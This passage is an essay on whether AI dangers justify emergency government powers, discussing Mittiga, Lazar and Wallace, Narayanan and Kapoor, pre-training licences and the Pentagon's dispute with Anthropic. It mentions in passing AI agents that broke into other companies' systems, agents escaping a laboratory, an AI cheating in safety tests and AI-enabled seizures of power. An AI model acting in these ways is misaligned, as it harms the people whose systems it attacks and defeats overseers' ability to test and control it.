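In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) replies with the example of an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century. People can avoid the worst only through sweeping measures that start now and last for decades. He thinks this is clearly an emergency that could justify special powers, even though the danger is neither sudden nor temporary.

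The asteroid would justify drastic action, but a parliament with decades of warning could authorise that action itself. It could raise taxes, order factories to build rockets and keep those laws in force for 50 years. The government would need special powers only for decisions that couldn't wait for a vote, or if parliament refused to act. In response to a refusal, Mittiga himself recommends mass protest and citizens' assemblies with legal authority, both of which fall far short of dictatorship.

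AI could create dangers of both kinds. If a swarm of agents escaped from a laboratory, a vote a few days later might come too late, but a ten-year limit on building more capable systems leaves plenty of time for a vote. Yoshua Bengio told New Humanist that people may not have decades to respond to AI, as they did with climate change. Even two years is long enough to legislate, though. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a $2 trillion relief package two weeks after the president declared a national emergency.

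It also isn't clear that authoritarian governments would do better. Lazar and Wallace point to research, which Mittiga had cited in a footnote, showing that democracies do more about climate change, especially if they have little corruption. Mittiga answers that no kind of government has done nearly enough and that the evidence favours neither side. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) agrees that authoritarianism isn't the answer, but doubts that the type of regime is the main constraint, since fossil-fuel interests can capture democracies and authoritarian governments alike. If the same is true of AI companies, abolishing the equal vote would sacrifice a lot for little or no extra safety. In *A Reply to Our Critics*, Lazar and Wallace deny that they are attacking a position nobody holds and add that they don't endorse institutions as they are.

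Poscharsky (2024), in *Democratic Legitimacy despite climate Emergency*, criticises the foundation itself. Rulers can't keep people safe unless they know what the threats are, and authoritarian rule tends to interrupt the flow of that information. Lazar and Wallace give an example from China, where local officials have switched off air-pollution monitors when readings rose. A government that punished unwelcome reports might be the last to learn that its own AI system was cheating in safety tests. This is a strong reason to protect critics and whistle-blowers during an emergency, but a weaker reason to hold elections, since a ruler could in principle listen to critics without facing voters.

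### Extraordinary measures and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, give three marks of an extraordinary government intervention:

- It restricts people because of harm that might happen, not harm that has happened.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

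A measure can have one of these marks or all of them, and the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to nonproliferation, which means preventing harm by restricting who may have a dangerous capability. Nuclear nonproliferation has required treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They expect AI to be harder to restrict, because its basic methods are well known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands, a government would have to control which models companies may release, and then perhaps what researchers may publish, and each advance in AI would give it a reason to demand more power.

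They would invest instead in resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. There is an encouraging precedent in software, where automated tools have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing.

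Resilience takes money and cooperation from many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this. Finding a weakness is also easier than fixing it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find flaws in important software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the project's public ledger, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

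Resilience depends partly on recovery, which is impossible after extinction. Defences can still help by stopping attacks, but they would have to be extremely good. Suppose that once a year somebody tries to release an engineered plague that would kill everyone. If defences stop 90% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds within 20 years is 88%. If they stop 99%, the chance is 18%.

Restricting access to AI could help about as much. If restrictions reduced the attempts to one every ten years, the chance of disaster would be 19% with the weaker defences and 2% with the stronger ones. But if the restrictions held for six months, they would prevent about half of one attempt out of 20. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right to ask how long nonproliferation can last. If it could last for decades, the danger of extinction would be a good reason to pursue it alongside resilience.

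Their essay is about misuse, and some of it doesn't apply to AI systems that cause harm on their own. OpenAI had built and was running the agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026, so a rule restricting the training of such agents would not burden an innocent party.

### Who may take the risk for everyone

People impose risks on one another all the time without asking permission. An American's chance of dying on the roads in a given year, for example, is about one in 9,000. Most people accept this risk because they use the roads too, elected legislatures make the traffic laws, and victims can claim against a driver's insurance.

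If training a new AI system carried a one in 9,000 risk of extinction, each American would be no more likely to die from it than from a year of traffic. But traffic never kills everyone at once. After a road accident, courts can award compensation and legislators can change the rules, while after extinction nobody would be left to do either. People can also lower their risk on the roads by driving less, but they couldn't lower their risk of extinction by not using the AI system.

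We still can't require every person's consent. If everyone had a veto over both building AI and banning it, one frightened person could block its development and one patient hoping for a cure could block a ban. So some institution has to decide for everyone, and a private company is poorly placed to do so. Its directors act for its shareholders, and its paying customers have agreed to its terms of service but their neighbours have not. Even if no law forbids the company to train a dangerous model, that may only be because legislators haven't considered the matter.

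Companies can reply that inventors have never needed the world's permission. That is a good reply for most inventions, because the harm is limited and the inventor can compensate the victims, but no company could compensate for an existential catastrophe, however careful or well-meaning it was.

A national legislature has a better claim to decide, because citizens endangered by its decisions can vote it out. But about 96% of humanity lives outside the United States and cannot vote for Congress, and future generations cannot vote anywhere. An agreement among many states would therefore carry more authority than an American law, although rivalry between states makes one hard to reach.

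Somebody also has to decide what counts as a catastrophe and which risks are worth taking. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a small and unrepresentative group has dominated the study of existential risk. Its approach combines the hope that people will become something better than human, the view that we should maximise total well-being, and the belief that the far future often matters most. They object that, under the definition of existential risk that grew out of this approach, a billion years of sustainable and fair living without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be.

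Cremer and Kemp warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe will do more harm than good. If experts think that a stagnant future is as bad as extinction, they may recommend gambles that most people would refuse. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly, bring in people with different views and make judgements of risk more democratic.

Deferring to experts is right for some judgements about AI and wrong for others. Whether an AI system can escape from a laboratory is a technical question, like whether a bridge will hold, and a vote can't answer it. But experts have no special authority on how large a risk of extinction is worth taking for a cure for cancer, or on whether a comfortable life under machine rule would be a disaster, because the answers depend on what people value.

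Voters don't always neglect such dangers, though Porter and Gibbons worry that they will. New Humanist reports that four in five Americans supported the bill on catastrophic AI risk that California's governor vetoed, and that intense lobbying by companies such as OpenAI helped defeat it. This is only modest evidence, since people who tell a pollster they support a bill may know little about it. But it suggests that voters would sometimes be more cautious than the people who now make these decisions.

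### A licence before training

Suppose Congress requires companies to get a licence before training any AI model with more than a certain amount of computing power. An agency has 90 days to assess a company's plans for containing and monitoring the system. The company can appeal to a court, and the law lapses after three years unless Congress renews it.

Requiring a licence to release a finished model would be less intrusive, but it would not prevent break-ins like those by OpenAI's agents, which happened before release.

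The law would be precautionary, and it would burden careful companies as well as careless ones. But it would not bypass normal government, because elected legislators would pass it and courts could review each decision. If the president created the same licence by emergency decree, it would have all the features of an extraordinary intervention. The decree would need a much stronger defence, even if the agency's experts did the same work in both cases, because Congress had time to act.

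The law's success is less certain. If better methods cut the computing power needed to train an equally capable model to a third each year, companies would need only a 27th as much after three years. A model that once required a licence could then fall below the threshold. The agency would have to keep lowering the threshold and would end up supervising universities and small businesses, the kind of growth in state power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Companies could also move their training abroad. The law is easiest to defend if it covers only the few largest projects and Congress uses the time to strengthen other defences.

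The licence would partly answer the question of consent, since elected representatives would decide whether a company may take the risk. But it would also give the government power over every leading AI company, and the government might use that power for purposes other than safety.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has already used its security powers against an AI company that wanted to limit what the military could do with its technology. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its AI, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

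Courts have disagreed about whether the government may do this. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

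The government has a reasonable case for making military policy itself, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. An army also needs to know that its software won't stop working in the middle of a battle because the supplier disapproves.

But Anthropic didn't need authority over military policy to refuse to sell its product for certain purposes. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could have bought from somebody else. The designation would be necessary only if ending the contract left a real danger, for example because other contractors had built Claude into weapons that Anthropic could still alter. Then the government could have required those contractors to remove it. If the aim was to punish Anthropic for asking for those terms, as the Californian court found in the parallel case, no danger from the software would justify the designation.

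The designation is precautionary, because it is based on what Anthropic might do. It doesn't entirely bypass normal government, since courts have reviewed it. Lazar and Wallace describe a similar order for emergencies in a democracy, where officials act first and others examine the decision afterwards. But review takes months, and a company may give in long before it ends.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the designation as a worrying example of government control over AI. Requiring a licence before training carries a similar risk, because a government might threaten to refuse one unless a company dropped its objections to mass surveillance. That would weaken one of the obstacles to an AI-enabled seizure of power. The Pentagon justified the designation only on ordinary national security grounds. If Schmelzle is right, an appeal to the survival of humanity would be even harder to resist.

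### Conditions for an emergency measure

A government may still face a danger from AI that can't wait for new legislation. Mittiga's tests of necessity, success and proportionality are a good start, but they leave the government to judge its own case. An emergency measure should meet all of these conditions:

1. The government describes the danger and how it could cause a catastrophe, and gives its evidence. If publication would help attackers, it shows the evidence to judges and to legislators from more than one party.
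2. The legislature can't act in time. It isn't enough that the legislature has refused to act.
3. The measure has a reasonable chance of working, even after taking into account what foreign rivals and people who ignore the law will do.
4. No milder measure would work as well, and the burden falls as far as possible on those who create the danger.
5. The people it restricts can challenge it quickly before a court that can overturn it.
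6. It expires within weeks unless the legislature votes to extend it, and each extension requires fresh evidence.
7. It leaves elections, courts and the press alone, so that people can still find out that the government was wrong and remove it.

The condition governments most easily forget is an expiry date. New Humanist notes that even the European Union's AI Act, which went through a full democratic process, provides for periodic reviews but has no firm end date.

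If runaway agents were attacking power stations from a data centre, an order to disconnect it could meet every condition. A ten-year ban on advanced AI could not meet them all if it were imposed by decree, although a legislature might have good reasons to pass the same ban as a law.

These conditions accept some risk that a deadlocked legislature will let a vital order expire and that everyone will die as a result. People who are sure that AI will kill everyone may find that reckless. But a government that could extend its own emergency powers indefinitely would also create an existential risk, because with AI doing the work of soldiers and police, it might never have to give up power. If an order is vital, the government should be able to persuade a majority of legislators, since their own lives would depend on it too.
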